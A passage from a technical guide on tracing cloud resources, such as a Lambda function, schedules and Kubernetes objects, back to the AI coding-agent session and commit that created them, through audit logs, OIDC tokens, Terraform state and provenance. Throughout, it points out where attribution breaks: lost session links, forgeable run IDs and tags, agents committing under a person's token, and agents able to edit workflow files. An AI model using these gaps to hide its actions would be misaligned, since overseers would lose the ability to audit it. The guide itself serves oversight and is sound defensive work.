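| AWS source identity | Survives | Survives if both policies allow it | Lost |
| AWS `transactionContext` | Not shown in Steele's demonstration | Not shown in Steele's demonstration | Not shown in Steele's demonstration |
| Google Cloud `serviceAccountDelegationInfo` | Survives, with each identity in order | Survives between projects, Google's nearest equivalent | Starts again |
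| Azure `correlationId` | No equivalent switch | No equivalent switch | Replaced by a new value |

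## How is a pipeline's cloud activity traced to the agent's commit?

The temporary key ID in F's creation entry leads back to R1's request for the Deploy role, where the AWS trail ends. Everything earlier is in the records of the code host where R1 ran, and what those contain depends on the product. Suppose the company uses GitHub and its pipeline service, GitHub Actions, and the agent is GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, formerly called the Copilot coding agent. In GitHub Actions, a file called a workflow defines each pipeline, and a run consists of one or more jobs.

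In session S1, the agent saves its work on b1 as commit c1 and opens pull request 214, a request to merge the branch. A person merges it, which puts commit m1 on the main branch and starts R1. GitHub gives R1 the run ID 5512. Every commit has a hash, an identifier computed from its contents, so even a small change to a commit produces a new hash. The path from S1 to F then has these join keys:

| Hop | Join key | Where an investigator finds it |
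| --- | --- | --- |
| S1 to c1 | Session link | In c1's commit message |
| c1 to pull request 214 | Hash of c1 | In the pull request's list of commits |
| Pull request 214 to m1 | Pull request number, hash of m1 | In the pull request, and usually in m1's title |
| m1 to R1 | Hash of m1, run ID | In GitHub's record of the run |
| R1 to the Deploy role session | Run ID | In the role session's name, if the workflow puts it there |
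| Deploy role session to F | Temporary key ID | In F's creation entry |

The merge and the request for the role are where the trail is most likely to break.

### From the session to the commit

GitHub's enterprise audit log identifies the agent directly, and the filter `actor:Copilot` shows its activity. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, the entry for opening pull request 214 would have the action `pull_request.create`, with `actor_is_agent` set to true and `user` set to the person who started the session. S1's identifier would be in `agent_session_id`, which GitHub includes only for events from an agent session.

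The commit itself also leads to S1. The session link that GitHub began adding to Copilot's commits in March 2026 is a trailer named `Agent-Logs-Url`, which is a line with a name and a value at the end of the commit message. Copilot has signed every commit since April 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), so anyone can check that the agent made the commit and that nobody has altered it. The signature covers the message as well as the code, so nobody can substitute another session's link without invalidating the signature.

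The pull request number alone is a weaker key, because one pull request can involve several sessions. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers 635,886 sessions of GitHub's cloud agents, collected from public repositories, across 363,624 tasks, or about 1.7 sessions per task. A task typically has one branch and one pull request, and each further request from the developer starts a new session. If a reviewer had asked Copilot for changes to b1, the `Agent-Logs-Url` line on each commit would show which session wrote it.

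In the same dataset, an investigator could easily mistake the run that produced the code for the one that deployed it. GitHub Actions also runs the agent's sessions, so S1 has its own workflow run, separate from R1. The user on that run is the agent's account, `copilot-swe-agent`. A search for runs connected with pull request 214 may return S1's run first.

### What merging does to the link

GitHub offers three merge methods, which GitHub's *Pull request merges* describes. They have different effects on c1.

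| Method | What arrives on the main branch | What happens to the session link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merge commit | c1 with its original hash, plus a commit that joins the two branches | Stays in c1's message |
| Rebase and merge | A copy of c1 with a new hash | Stays in the copy's message |
| Squash and merge | One new commit that combines the whole branch | Depends on the new commit's message |

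Rebasing c1 creates a commit with a new hash, so searching for c1's hash won't find the rebased commit, but searching for the link still will. The agent's signature doesn't carry over because it covers only the original commit.

Whether the link survives a squash depends on the number of commits and the repository's settings. By default, GitHub reuses the message of a single commit, which would include the link, and lists all the messages if there are several commits (GitHub, *About pull request merges*). But administrators can choose a default that contains only the pull request's title, or its title and description. The link is then lost unless the message includes the description and the description contains the link. GitHub introduced these settings in 2022, long before the session link existed (*New options for controlling the default commit message*). The person who merges can also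 edit the message.

This seems to have happened to a Copilot change in Z3, a widely used theorem prover, in June 2026. In the copy of Z3's history that Libre-Chip (2026) hosts, the commit looks like a squash. Its message describes the change and lists `copilot-swe-agent[bot]` as a co-author, but it has no `Agent-Logs-Url` link and lists no person as a co-author. By then GitHub was adding the link to all of the agent's commits, so the merge probably dropped it.

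An investigator can still recover the trail, because the title of that commit ends with the pull request number, 9702. The pull request lists the original commits, which have the links. For m1, the investigator would go from pull request number 214 to c1 and then to S1, one more step than reading the link from m1.

Even when the link survives a squash, software may not find it. Git recognises trailers only at the end of a message, and a squash message that lists several commits can leave their trailers in the middle. One commit in a history on git.cynarski.dev has a co-author line in the middle of its message for this reason. Layout can cause the same problem. In *fix(agentic): keep Closes and Changelog in separate paragraphs so trailers parse*, xuwang found that Git didn't recognise a `Changelog` trailer when a line with `Closes` and an issue number was directly above it. The project's tools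 then silently left entries out of its changelog. Searching the whole message for `Agent-Logs-Url` is safer than relying on Git's list of trailers.

A squash also combines different authors' commits into one. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) examined 3,940 pull requests from four coding agents and found that only 54.1% consisted entirely of agent commits. If a person had added a commit to b1, m1 would contain both authors' lines, and an investigator would need the original commits to tell who declared F.

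A "merged" label on a pull request doesn't prove that the pull request was approved. GitHub also applies the label when the commits reach the main branch by another route, such as a different pull request, even if the first one didn't satisfy the branch's protection rules.

### When the agent uses a person's token

All of this assumes that GitHub has a record of the agent's involvement. An agent on a developer's laptop often commits by running Git in the shell, as *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes, and it may not add a line that identifies it. If it pushes b1 with the developer's token, the audit entry names only the developer and has no `agent_session_id`. In that case, c1 also has no session link unless the agent's own software adds one.

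Commit records can omit the agent that made a commit. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports that language-model sessions made all 2,778 commits in a mathematics project's repository, but only 788 (28.4%) named an agent as author or co-author. Early on, the agents ran in developers' terminals and used the Git credentials already on the machines. The project set up separate agent accounts and co-author lines only later.

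Inferring from a commit's message and changes whether an agent made it isn't reliable enough. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the agents' signatures from a dataset of 7.8 million commits and trained detectors to recognise the agents' work. The most useful clues were the length of the message and the size of the change. The typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a person's. But agents had made only 5.9% of the commits in the test, and at that rate the best detector's precision was 0.332, so about two-thirds of the commits it flagged had never carried an agent's signature. Some of those may have been unsigned agent work, since "human" in this dataset means only that there was no recognised sign of an agent. The true precision could therefore be somewhat higher, by an unknown amount. Horikawa and colleagues recommend recording the agent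 when it commits, because later detection can't recover a missing signature.

GitHub also lets enterprise customers with managed accounts collect session data, including prompts and tool calls, from the command-line and editor versions of Copilot that run on laptops. If the agent ran `git commit`, the command should be in that data with a user ID and a time. GitHub's list of fields doesn't include a commit hash, so an investigator would have to match the command to c1 by its time and content. The data wouldn't include other companies' agents that run outside Copilot.

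### Whom GitHub names as starting the run

GitHub's record of R1 contains the hash of m1, so it is easy to find the run from the commit. The run's `actor` field names the account that initiated it, which here belongs to the person who merged. The agent doesn't appear in that field, even though it wrote everything that R1 deploys.

Suppose R1 fails and an engineer reruns it. GitHub keeps the person who merged as the `actor` and records the engineer in a separate field, `triggering_actor`. The rerun also uses the original actor's permissions (GitHub's *Differentiating triggering actor from executing actor* announced this change). The run ID stays the same, and a counter called `run_attempt` goes up. If the second attempt creates F, the engineer started that attempt, but the `actor` field still contains the name of the person who merged.

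Companies often use one workflow to build software and another to deploy it, and the records differ according to how the first starts the second:

- If the first workflow calls a reusable workflow, the called jobs are part of the same run, so the actor and run ID don't change.
- If the first workflow starts the second with the token that GitHub gives every job, the second run's actor is `github-actions[bot]`, an account shared by every workflow that does this.
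- If the second workflow starts whenever the first one finishes, the event that starts it contains the first run's ID. However, GitHub associates the second run with the newest commit on the main branch, which may be later than m1.

In the last two cases, the first workflow should pass its run ID and commit hash to the second, which should record them. A workflow can also start an agent. In Richards and colleagues' data, 1.9% of sessions began because a workflow run had failed.

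### The token that R1 exchanges for a role

R1 needs AWS credentials to create F. Companies used to store a permanent AWS key in GitHub, but a job can now prove its identity with OpenID Connect (OIDC), the standard for signed tokens that trusted identity propagation also uses. The job requests a token from GitHub, which issues one containing signed statements about the job, called claims. The job then sends the token to AWS in a call to `AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity`, along with the name of the role to assume, Deploy, and a name for the role session. AWS checks GitHub's signature and Deploy's trust policy, then returns a temporary credential.

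GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* lists more than twenty claims. The table shows the ones that matter most for tracing, with the values they would have for R1. The last column is based on the sample log entry that AWS publishes for this call.

| Claim | Value for R1 | In CloudTrail by default? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `iss` (issuer) | GitHub's token service | Yes, as the provider |
| `aud` (audience) | AWS's token service | Yes |
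| `sub` (subject) | The repository and the main branch | Yes |
| `actor` | The person who merged | No |
| `run_id` | 5512 | No |
| `run_attempt` | 1 | No |
| `workflow_ref` | The path and branch of the workflow file | No |
| `workflow_sha` | The commit that the workflow file came from | No |
| `jti` | A unique ID for this token | No |

The token has no claim for `triggering_actor`, so AWS couldn't use it to identify who had re-run R1. GitHub's tokens also contain a `sha` claim with the hash of the commit that the run is for, although GitHub's reference lists only `workflow_sha`. The two hashes should be the same for R1, because the workflow file is part of m1, but neither is recorded in CloudTrail.

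trackr.live's *GitHub OIDC to AWS*, a guide to detecting misuse of these roles, also finds that AWS logs only the subject, the audience and the provider. The subject is the useful one, but it is the same for every run from the same branch. If the job uses a GitHub environment (a named deployment target such as "Production"), the environment's name replaces the branch in the subject. For a job that a pull request starts outside an environment, the subject has the words `pull_request` and no pull request number.

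Since February 2026, an AWS role's trust policy has been able to test GitHub's `actor`, `ref`, `workflow` and several other claims, as AWS (2026) announced. A company could therefore block any run started by Copilot's account from assuming the Deploy role. But AWS lists all of these claims as unavailable once the role session begins, and its list of claims doesn't include the run ID or a commit hash. CloudTrail therefore may not record who started a run, even when the trust policy checked it.

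By default, an investigator has a repository, probably a branch, and a time. These may be enough to identify the run in a quiet repository. trackr.live estimates that a company with around 200 active repositories makes low thousands of these requests a day. At 2,000 a day, each repository would average ten, so R1 might be the only run from main around that time. In a large shared repository that deploys every few minutes, several runs would match.

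### Putting the run ID in the session name

The simplest fix is to include the run ID in the name of the role session, which CloudTrail copies into the entry for every call that R1 makes as Deploy. Many workflows waste this field. AWS's standard GitHub Actions step for obtaining credentials uses the name `GitHubActions` unless told otherwise, according to a copy of its instructions on Ecosyste.ms, and GitHub's own sample workflow uses the fixed name `samplerolesession`. The example in *GitHub: workflow authentication to AWS using OIDC* (2026) does better by adding the run ID. It's worth adding the attempt as well:

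```
role-session-name: gha-${{ github.run_id }}-${{ github.run_attempt }}
```

F's creation entry would then contain `gha-5512-1`, so the investigator could go straight to R1 and from there to m1, pull request 214, c1 and S1. An investigator can also start from S1, follow the chain to run 5512 and search CloudTrail for `gha-5512-1`, which returns F, RF and T but not the company's other deployments.

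This method has the same weakness as source identity, because the workflow chooses the value and AWS can check only its format. Anyone who can change the workflow file can put in a false run ID. That may include the agent, since the file is in the same repository as the code. GitHub signs the subject, so an investigator should check the run ID against it. Run 5512 should exist, belong to the repository in the subject and have been running when AWS issued the credential. A false ID that passed all these checks would have to be the ID of another run in the same repository at about the same time.

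GitHub also lets administrators change which claims make up the subject. Its examples add stable values, such as the path of a reusable workflow. Adding `run_id` in the same way should give CloudTrail a run ID that the workflow can't forge. But the subject would then differ on every run, so the trust policy would need a wildcard where it could otherwise require an exact match. trackr.live blames loose subject matching for many of the roles that outsiders have been able to assume, so a company would have to write that wildcard carefully.

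Sources disagree about whether session tags could link the activity to the commit instead. trackr.live recommends mapping GitHub's claims to tags and credits Steele with the method. But Steele's article, cur.at's *AWS federation comes to GitHub Actions*, explains that this isn't directly possible, because AWS requires the tags in a specific format. AWS's sample entry supports Steele, since its tags and source identity both arrive inside the identity provider's token. A workflow can get around this by assuming two roles in turn. It uses GitHub's token to obtain a role with almost no permissions, then calls `AssumeRole` from that role to obtain Deploy, supplying m1's hash as the source identity. F's entry would then contain the commit hash, although the workflow would again be choosing the value.

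### Signed build provenance

Build provenance gives another route from F to m1, one that doesn't depend on role sessions. It is a signed record of how a pipeline made a file, and many pipelines can produce one. Two common standards are in-toto, which defines the form of a signed statement about one or more files, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which defines what such a statement should contain about a build. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) summarises the contents as the resulting file, the build system, the build's definition and parameters, and its dependencies. The build system in *Kettle* (2026), for instance, produces an in-toto statement in SLSA's format that includes the source commit and digests (hashes of the contents) of the source files and build tools.

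Suppose R1 packages F's code and signs a statement that gives the package's hash and names m1 as the source. AWS Lambda reports a hash of the code package that each function runs. If F's hash matches the one in the statement, the investigator knows that F's code came from m1, even if the role session is named `GitHubActions` and three other runs were under way.

The statement begins at the commit, though, so it doesn't lead back to S1. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, point out that in-toto and SLSA have no standard way to record that a particular agent session affected a particular commit. A valid signature also proves only that the expected signer produced the contents, not that they are true or complete. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* warns against treating provenance as proof that an authorized human approved the change. Even the build's own identity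 can be uncertain. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) describes an industry meeting where participants complained of inconsistent OIDC behaviour and of not knowing which program had actually run a build. Some suggested giving agents their own identities in these records.

Kainan and Hershman propose another in-toto statement to cover what happens before the commit. The software that runs the agent would sign it when the agent commits. It would list the sessions that contributed, with a digest of each session's log, an accountable owner and any reviewers. A deployment system could then refuse a commit that had no such statement. Both work for JFrog, which sells software for storing and checking build files, and they report no results from using the design. Squashing and rebasing would also cause a problem, because the statement would apply to c1's hash but the pipeline deploys m1. Something would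 have to issue a new statement after the merge or connect the two hashes.

Build provenance is also limited to what a pipeline builds. F's code package is a file with a hash, so a provenance statement can cover it. AWS creates RF and T from settings in a request, and a statement about the package doesn't cover them.

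## How are resources declared in code traced to the change that declared them?

By the time run R1 holds the Deploy role, an investigator can connect it to merge m1 and session S1. The investigator also needs the definition link from each resource to the lines of code that declare it, because one run can deploy several people's changes and can create resources that don't appear in the latest merge. For example, deploying an unrelated fix can recreate a function that someone deleted by hand.

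How to trace a resource to the change that declared it depends on the tool that creates resources from declarations. Suppose the company uses Terraform, an infrastructure-as-code tool made by HashiCorp.

### From a declaration to an API call

The agent's declaration of function F might start like this:

```
resource "aws_lambda_function" "daily_export" {
  function_name = "daily-export"
  role          = aws_iam_role.export.arn
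```

R1 runs Terraform, which compares the declarations with its state, a file that lists the resources it already manages. Terraform also queries AWS for the current settings of those resources. F is in the code but not in the state, so Terraform plans to create it. F's declaration refers to RF, so Terraform must create RF first. A plug-in called a provider sends AWS the request for each step, such as `CreateFunction` for F, and signs it with Deploy's credential. AWS returns F's identifier, and Terraform saves it in the state under F's address, `aws_lambda_function.daily_export`.

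CloudTrail records the requests under Deploy. Terraform's own records add the following:

| Record | What it contains about F | What it lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | F's address, the planned action and sometimes a reason | Who wrote the declaration |
| State | F's address and its identifier in AWS | Who wrote the declaration, when and why |
| Run record in HCP Terraform | The commit and pull request, if HashiCorp's service is connected to the repository | The agent session, unless the commit message has a link to it |

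The plan comes closest to explaining why a resource appeared. According to HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview*, the plan lists an action for every resource in the configuration, including those that won't change. If an action has the reason `replace_because_cannot_update`, the resource looks new in CloudTrail but only replaces one that the provider couldn't update in place. A separate list, `resource_drift`, contains changes that happened outside Terraform. If someone had deleted F by hand, the next plan should include the deletion in that list and, separately, an action to recreate F. But Terraform saves a plan to a file only if the pipeline runs it with that option, and many pipelines discard the file afterwards.

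Terraform's state lists the resources Terraform manages but not who requested them. Its main purpose, according to HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, is to map declarations to real objects. It also describes only the present, so a single state file can't show when F first appeared.

HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, keeps past states as numbered versions. According to HashiCorp's *State versions API reference*, a version can link to the run that produced it, the user who created it and the commit that the run used. An investigator can find the run that added F by going back through the versions to the first one that contains it. A sample in HashiCorp's *Configuration versions API reference* shows that the commit information includes the pull request number, the sender's username and the full commit message. For F, that message might well include the link to S1.

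The commit information exists only when HCP Terraform itself fetches the code from the repository. In the example, GitHub Actions runs Terraform and would probably upload the code. The link to the commit information is empty in HashiCorp's sample for an uploaded configuration, so the investigator would then need GitHub's record of R1 instead. Old versions of the state may also be gone. On the free plan, HashiCorp promises to keep the latest state of each workspace (a separately managed set of resources) and the last 100 states across all workspaces, and it deletes the others after six months.

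### From F back to the commit

With the state and the repository, an investigator can trace F to its declaration without any run record:

1. Take F's identifier from its creation entry in CloudTrail.
2. Search the company's Terraform states for that identifier, and read off the address.
3. In the code that R1 deployed, find the block with that type and name.
4. Run `git blame` on the block, which prints the last commit that changed each line.

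If the person who merged pull request 214 squashed it, `git blame` gives m1, which can be traced through the pull request to c1 and S1. If they used a merge commit, `git blame` gives c1 directly.

The third step takes some searching because the address gives the resource's module, type and name but not its file or line. It's important to search the version of the code that R1 deployed, since the block may be elsewhere or missing in the current version.

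The fourth step can give the wrong answer if anyone has edited the block since. For example, if a developer later reindents the file, `git blame` attributes every line to that developer. Running `git log -S` with the text `"daily_export"` lists the commits that added or removed that text, and the oldest is usually the one that introduced F.

### When the line has a different author

Resources declared through modules are the hardest to trace, because the code that declares the resource is separate from the decision to create it. Suppose the agent had declared F by calling a "scheduled function" module that a platform team wrote two years ago. F's address would be something like `module.daily_export.aws_lambda_function.this`, and `git blame` on the resource block would show the platform team. The agent wrote only the module call, which is often in a different repository. Terraform's plan gives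 the source of each module, so the investigator can find both blocks.

Similarly, when a declaration asks for several copies of a server, the second copy, with the address `aws_instance.example[1]`, may exist because someone changed a count from 1 to 2 in a settings file. The plan lists the values that a count refers to, which helps to find that file. If a module call doesn't fix a version, the module can also change without any commit to the company's own repository when its owner releases a new version.

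Other cases need different corrections:

- An imported resource existed before Terraform managed it. If the agent wrote a declaration for an old bucket and imported it, `git blame` would name the agent, but the bucket's creation entry would be older than the commit. The same bucket could even have two declarations. HashiCorp guarantees one declaration per object only for objects that Terraform creates, and leaves it to users to avoid duplicates when they import.
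- If a developer renames F's block and tells Terraform about the move, F keeps running and the plan records its old address as `previous_address`. If the developer doesn't, Terraform deletes F and creates a new function under the new name.
- If a script generates the Terraform files, `git blame` leads to whoever last ran the script, or to nothing if the pipeline generates them during the run. The real origin is the script's input.
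- Terraform can also stop managing a resource without destroying it, as HashiCorp's *Manage resources in Terraform state* explains. F would then keep running but be missing from the current state, so the investigator would have to search older versions.

Applying the but-for test to Terraform's plans is more reliable than using `git blame`. If `module.daily_export.aws_lambda_function.this` is in the plan for m1 but not in a plan made from the code just before m1, then m1 introduced the address, no matter who wrote the module. This check takes more work and requires the module versions and settings from the day of m1. It also wouldn't separate the agent's changes from a colleague's if m1 contained both.

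The pipeline can put some of this information into CloudTrail from the start. Every request to AWS has a User-Agent header, a short text describing the program that sent it, and AWS's *Frequently asked questions (FAQ)* for one of its Terraform providers explains that this text is available in CloudTrail. If the pipeline sets the environment variable `TF_APPEND_USER_AGENT`, the provider adds its value to the header, according to documentation on pkg.go.dev. R1 could use the variable for m1's full hash and leave the session name for the run ID. *Supporting module-scoped User-Agents with Terraform Protocol V5* (jar-b, 2025) describes a design that lets a module's author add their own text, so CloudTrail could show which shared module a request came from. AWS doesn't verify the header, so anyone with Deploy's credential can write anything in it.

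### CloudFormation stacks

With CloudFormation, AWS's own infrastructure-as-code service, AWS makes the creation requests itself. R1 would send a template containing the declarations in a `CreateStack` call, and CloudFormation would create everything in the template as one group, called a stack. CloudTrail records who made this call, which in AWS's sample entry is a user named Alice. The entry contains the names of the template's parameters but not their values, so if the number of servers were a parameter, the log wouldn't show how many Alice requested.

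A setting determines whose name is on F's own creation entry. By default, CloudFormation uses a temporary session that it generates from the requester's credentials, according to AWS's *CloudFormation service role*, so F's entry should still lead to Deploy. AWS's *Forward access sessions* (2025) describes the general mechanism for this, in which AWS services pass on the requester's identity, permissions and session attributes.

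A company can instead give the stack a service role, which adds another identity switch. CloudFormation then uses that role for every operation on the stack, no matter who requests it, and nobody can detach the role from the stack afterwards. All of the stack's resources therefore appear under one role, even if several pipeline runs created them. To identify the right run, the investigator must find the last `CreateStack` or `UpdateStack` call on that stack before F appeared.

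This requires the stack's identifier, which CloudFormation attaches to resources as a tag (a name and value stored with the resource). AWS's *CloudFormation resource tagging* lists three tags that CloudFormation adds automatically: the stack's identifier, the stack's name and the resource's "logical ID", which is its name in the template. Like a Terraform address, the logical ID identifies the resource's block in the code, so the investigator can search the template for it and run `git blame` on the block. Users can't edit or delete these tags. But AWS explains that these stack-level tags reach only resources whose type has a `Tags` property. For other resources, the investigator can check the stack's list of its resources.

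### Origin tags

A company can add its own tags, such as `agent-session` with the value S1. An origin tag stays with the resource, so someone who finds F two years later can read the tag even if the logs have expired. A search for `agent-session = S1` also finds every resource that has the tag, without any joins.

HashiCorp's experience suggests that tags alone can't trace every resource. Early prototypes of Terraform had no state file and used tags to match declarations to resources, but HashiCorp abandoned this because some resources and some cloud providers don't support tags. Schedule T might be such a resource, since AWS's EventBridge Scheduler supports tags on groups of schedules but not on individual ones.

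Anyone with permission to tag F can also remove its origin tag or replace it with another session's. CloudTrail records changes to tags, so an investigator who doubts a tag can check whether anyone has changed it since F was created. An agent that copies an old block of code as a starting point may copy its tag too.

Tagging every resource with the current commit creates a less obvious problem. A pipeline could put the commit hash in Terraform's default tags, which apply to all the resources in a configuration. But the next deployment would supply a new hash, so Terraform would update the tag on every resource, including F. The tag would then identify the latest deployment instead of the one that created F. To record F's origin, the value has to stay fixed after creation. The simplest way to do this is to write the session identifier into F's own block, where later deployments won't change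 it.

I would use origin tags to find candidates quickly, then confirm them against the state and the commit history. A missing tag is very weak evidence about where a resource came from.

### Controllers that create resources themselves

Terraform compares the code with the cloud only when someone runs it, whereas reconcilers do so continuously. Reconcilers are most common in Kubernetes, a system that runs programs on a group of machines called a cluster. Suppose the agent's branch had also declared a small web page for viewing the exports, and the company runs its web pages on Kubernetes.

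The declaration would be a Deployment (unrelated to the Deploy role), a Kubernetes object that specifies which program to run and how many copies. R1 sends it to the cluster's API server, which handles all requests. A reconciler called the Deployment controller detects the new object and creates a ReplicaSet, which keeps the right number of copies running. The ReplicaSet controller then creates the copies, called Pods.

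| Object | Identity in the cluster's audit log | Owner named in the object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deployment | Deploy, or the cluster's name for it | None |
| ReplicaSet | The Deployment controller's service account | The Deployment |
| Pod | The ReplicaSet controller's service account | The ReplicaSet |

The second column assumes that the program running Kubernetes' built-in controllers was started with the option `--use-service-account-credentials`. *Using RBAC Authorization*, from the Kubernetes documentation, explains that each controller has its own service account only if this option is set. Otherwise, all of them share one credential, and the log shows the same creator for ReplicaSets, Pods and many other resources.

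The third column is more useful for tracing. Every object has a unique identifier, and the `ownerReferences` field contains the name and identifier of the object's owner. Kubernetes' *Owners and Dependents* says that Kubernetes sets this field automatically for the built-in types. An investigator can therefore go from a Pod to its ReplicaSet and then to the Deployment, and check the audit log to see who created the Deployment. The identifier is a better join key than the name, because deleting a Deployment and recreating it with the same name gives it a new identifier.

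Owner references also have gaps. Users can edit them, and an owner can't be in a different namespace (a named section of the cluster) from its dependent. Many companies install extra controllers for databases, certificates and so on. The developers of those controllers have to add the references themselves, as kube.rs' *Garbage Collection* instructs, and if they forget, the objects their controllers create have no recorded owner. After a Pod is deleted, its owner reference survives only if the audit log kept the contents of the request that created the Pod.

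Another field, `managedFields`, records which program, called the manager, last set each part of an object, and when. This is useful if the agent changed an existing Deployment instead of creating one. The manager's name can be quite specific, such as `strimzi-kafka-operator` in an example from Strimzi (2026), a project for running the Kafka messaging system on Kubernetes. But programs can choose their own names. The command-line tool `kubectl` uses "kubectl" by default, whoever runs it, and for some requests the API server infers a name from the User-Agent header. Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply* also explains that a program that changes a value replaces the previous manager, so if an autoscaler has since adjusted the number of copies, `managedFields` no longer shows that the agent had set it.

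### GitOps, and why deleted resources come back

Many companies run a GitOps controller, such as Argo CD or Flux, inside the cluster instead of letting pipelines change it. The controller watches a repository and applies whatever the main branch declares. After the merge, it would fetch m1 and create the Deployment under its own service account. The audit log would contain neither Deploy nor the person who merged, and as with Deploy, the same account may create objects for every team.

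The commit hash links a resource to the change that declared it. Argo CD and Flux both record the commit they last applied and usually label the objects they manage, so an investigator can go from the Deployment to the controller's record, and from there to m1. However, the controller may since have applied many other commits that still contain the agent's declaration. The last applied commit is therefore often not the one that introduced the Deployment, and the investigator has to use `git log -S` to find the one that did.

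Suppose an operator tries to remove the agent's web page by deleting its Pods. The ReplicaSet controller detects too few copies and creates new ones. If the operator deletes the ReplicaSet, the Deployment controller creates another. Deleting the Deployment works better, because Kubernetes by default also deletes everything the Deployment owns, as Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection* describes. But if the GitOps controller is set to correct differences from the repository, it will soon recreate the Deployment, and new Pods will follow.

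Kubernetes also does this with some of its own settings. If an administrator edits the built-in role `system:discovery`, the API server overwrites the edit when it next restarts, unless the administrator has turned this off.

The trigger link for the new Pods leads to the operator who deleted the old ones, much as it led to an uninvolved developer when a pipeline recreated F. The web page will keep returning until someone removes the agent's lines from the repository, so the investigator has to trace the Pods back to the declaration, even after identifying the controller that created them.

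Removing the lines doesn't always remove the object either. Some GitOps set-ups leave it running unless someone has turned on "pruning", so the operator should check that it is gone.

### When the audit log is too sparse

All of this depends on what the cluster's audit log contains. Kubernetes' *Auditing* says that the API server logs no events unless an administrator supplies a policy file. The policy assigns each request one of four levels: `None`, `Metadata` (who, when, which operation and which object), `Request` (also the contents of the request) and `RequestResponse` (also the reply). The first matching rule decides the level, so a broad rule can override a more specific one below it. If the API server sends its log to an outside service, it buffers up to 10,000 events by default and drops events when the buffer overflows. Managed services can add another filter. Google Cloud's *Audit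 policy* describes a second policy, on top of the Kubernetes one, that affects which entries reach the customer's logs.

Kubo's *We Couldn't Reconstruct What an AI Agent Did to Our Kubernetes API* (2026) describes a company that had begun running an AI agent on K3s, a small version of Kubernetes. The team saw signs that the agent had acted on resources in the cluster and wanted to know whether it had changed any configuration by mistake. The audit log showed only which service account had called the API and when.

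The team found two causes. The audit policy recorded too little about each request, so the log showed that the agent had updated a Pod but not which setting it had changed. Several agent tasks also shared a service account or reused a token, so the log recorded them all under one name. Kubo's team also complained that the log didn't show what the agent was trying to do, but no audit level would have fixed that, because the agent's reasons aren't part of its request. They would have to come from the agent's session log.

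This is only one case, and Kubo is describing its own cluster in an article that also promotes an agent product. But both causes are easy to reproduce from Kubernetes' documentation, and I expect them to be common. `managedFields` might have helped a little because it records when a program last set each field, but it couldn't have distinguished between tasks that used the same program.

The first cause is easy to fix for the objects that matter most here. A policy can record the full request whenever anyone creates or changes a Deployment, a scheduled job or a set of permissions, and keep `Metadata` for the rest. Secrets should stay at `Metadata`, as they do in Kubernetes' own example policy, because those requests contain passwords and keys. Fixing the second cause requires giving each agent task its own service account before it starts, since nobody can add the missing names to entries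 that the API server has already written.

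## How are scheduled jobs and serverless functions traced after the agent has gone?

Session S1 ended before function F existed, and schedule T has started F every day since, with no agent involved. If F creates another bucket six months from now, the log entry that connects F to the agent will be six months older than the entry for that bucket.

Tracing such a bucket requires two kinds of record. A definition record shows who created or changed a job or function, and a run record shows that it ran. After six months, F has run about 180 times but may have only one definition record. The run records show what F did and when, but only the definition record links F to the agent.

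### What AWS records about F

F runs on AWS Lambda, and T belongs to a separate AWS service, EventBridge Scheduler. Between them they can produce these records:

| Record | What it shows | Kind | On by default? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `CreateFunction20150331` | Deploy created F and gave it the role RF | Definition | Yes |
| `UpdateFunctionCode20150331v2` | Who replaced F's code | Definition | Yes |
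| `UpdateFunctionConfiguration20150331v2` | Who changed F's settings | Definition | Yes |
| `PublishVersion20150331` | Who saved a numbered version of F | Definition | Yes |
| `CreateSchedule` | Deploy created T | Definition | Yes |
| `Invoke` | Who called F, and which version ran | Run | No |
| F's own log | Time, request ID and version of each run | Run | Yes, if RF has permission to write logs |

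All but the last are CloudTrail entries. CloudTrail separates management events, which create or change resources, from data events, which are operations on or inside a resource. According to AWS's Lambda documentation, CloudTrail logs management events by default but leaves out most data events, which are often numerous and cost extra. Calling a function is a data event, and AWS's *How do I see who invoked my Lambda function?* confirms that CloudTrail doesn't log `Invoke` calls until the customer turns this on. By default, then, the audit log shows that F ran on a given day only if F caused a management event, such as creating B.

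CloudTrail's definition entries are also incomplete, because they omit the code package that R1 uploaded and F's environment variables. The missing code is the smaller problem, because CloudTrail normally keeps Lambda's reply to the request, which includes a hash of the package. An investigator can compare that hash with the signed build provenance for m1. Environment variables have no such hash. If F reads A2's instructions from one of them, anyone who edits the variable changes what A2 does, and CloudTrail shows only that someone changed F's settings.

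F's creation entry may also have expired. CloudTrail's built-in event history goes back 90 days, so after six months the entry survives only if the company saved it. The company could have used a "trail", which copies entries to a storage bucket, or an event data store in CloudTrail Lake, which keeps them in searchable form.

### From the bucket to the session

With these records, an investigator can trace B to the agent in four steps:

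1. B's creation entry shows that the caller was using RF. Lambda uses the function's name as the name of the role session, so the entry also contains `daily-export`, which is F's name.
2. F's own log shows which run was under way when B appeared, with its request ID and version.
3. CloudTrail shows the last change to F's code before that run. For B, this is F's creation, by the Deploy session `gha-5512-1`.
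4. Run 5512 leads to m1, pull request 214, c1 and S1.

T isn't on this path. The investigator needs T to stop F from running again, but not to find out who wrote the code that created B. In the example, R1 created both F and T, so both lead to the agent. If a developer had written the schedule, T would lead to that developer instead.

The second step matches times, which works well for a job that runs once a day but badly for a function that runs many times a second. The temporary key ID doesn't separate the runs either, because Lambda reuses one environment for several runs and they can share a credential. A better method is for F to log the request ID that AWS returns when F creates a bucket. CloudTrail's entry for B contains the same ID, which links B to one run.

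### When several functions share a role

If six functions run as RF, the role alone no longer shows which of them created B. *The Dark Side of Flexibility* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real application like this, which AWS developed to help customers manage deployments. Its six functions all run as a role called `LambdaRole`.

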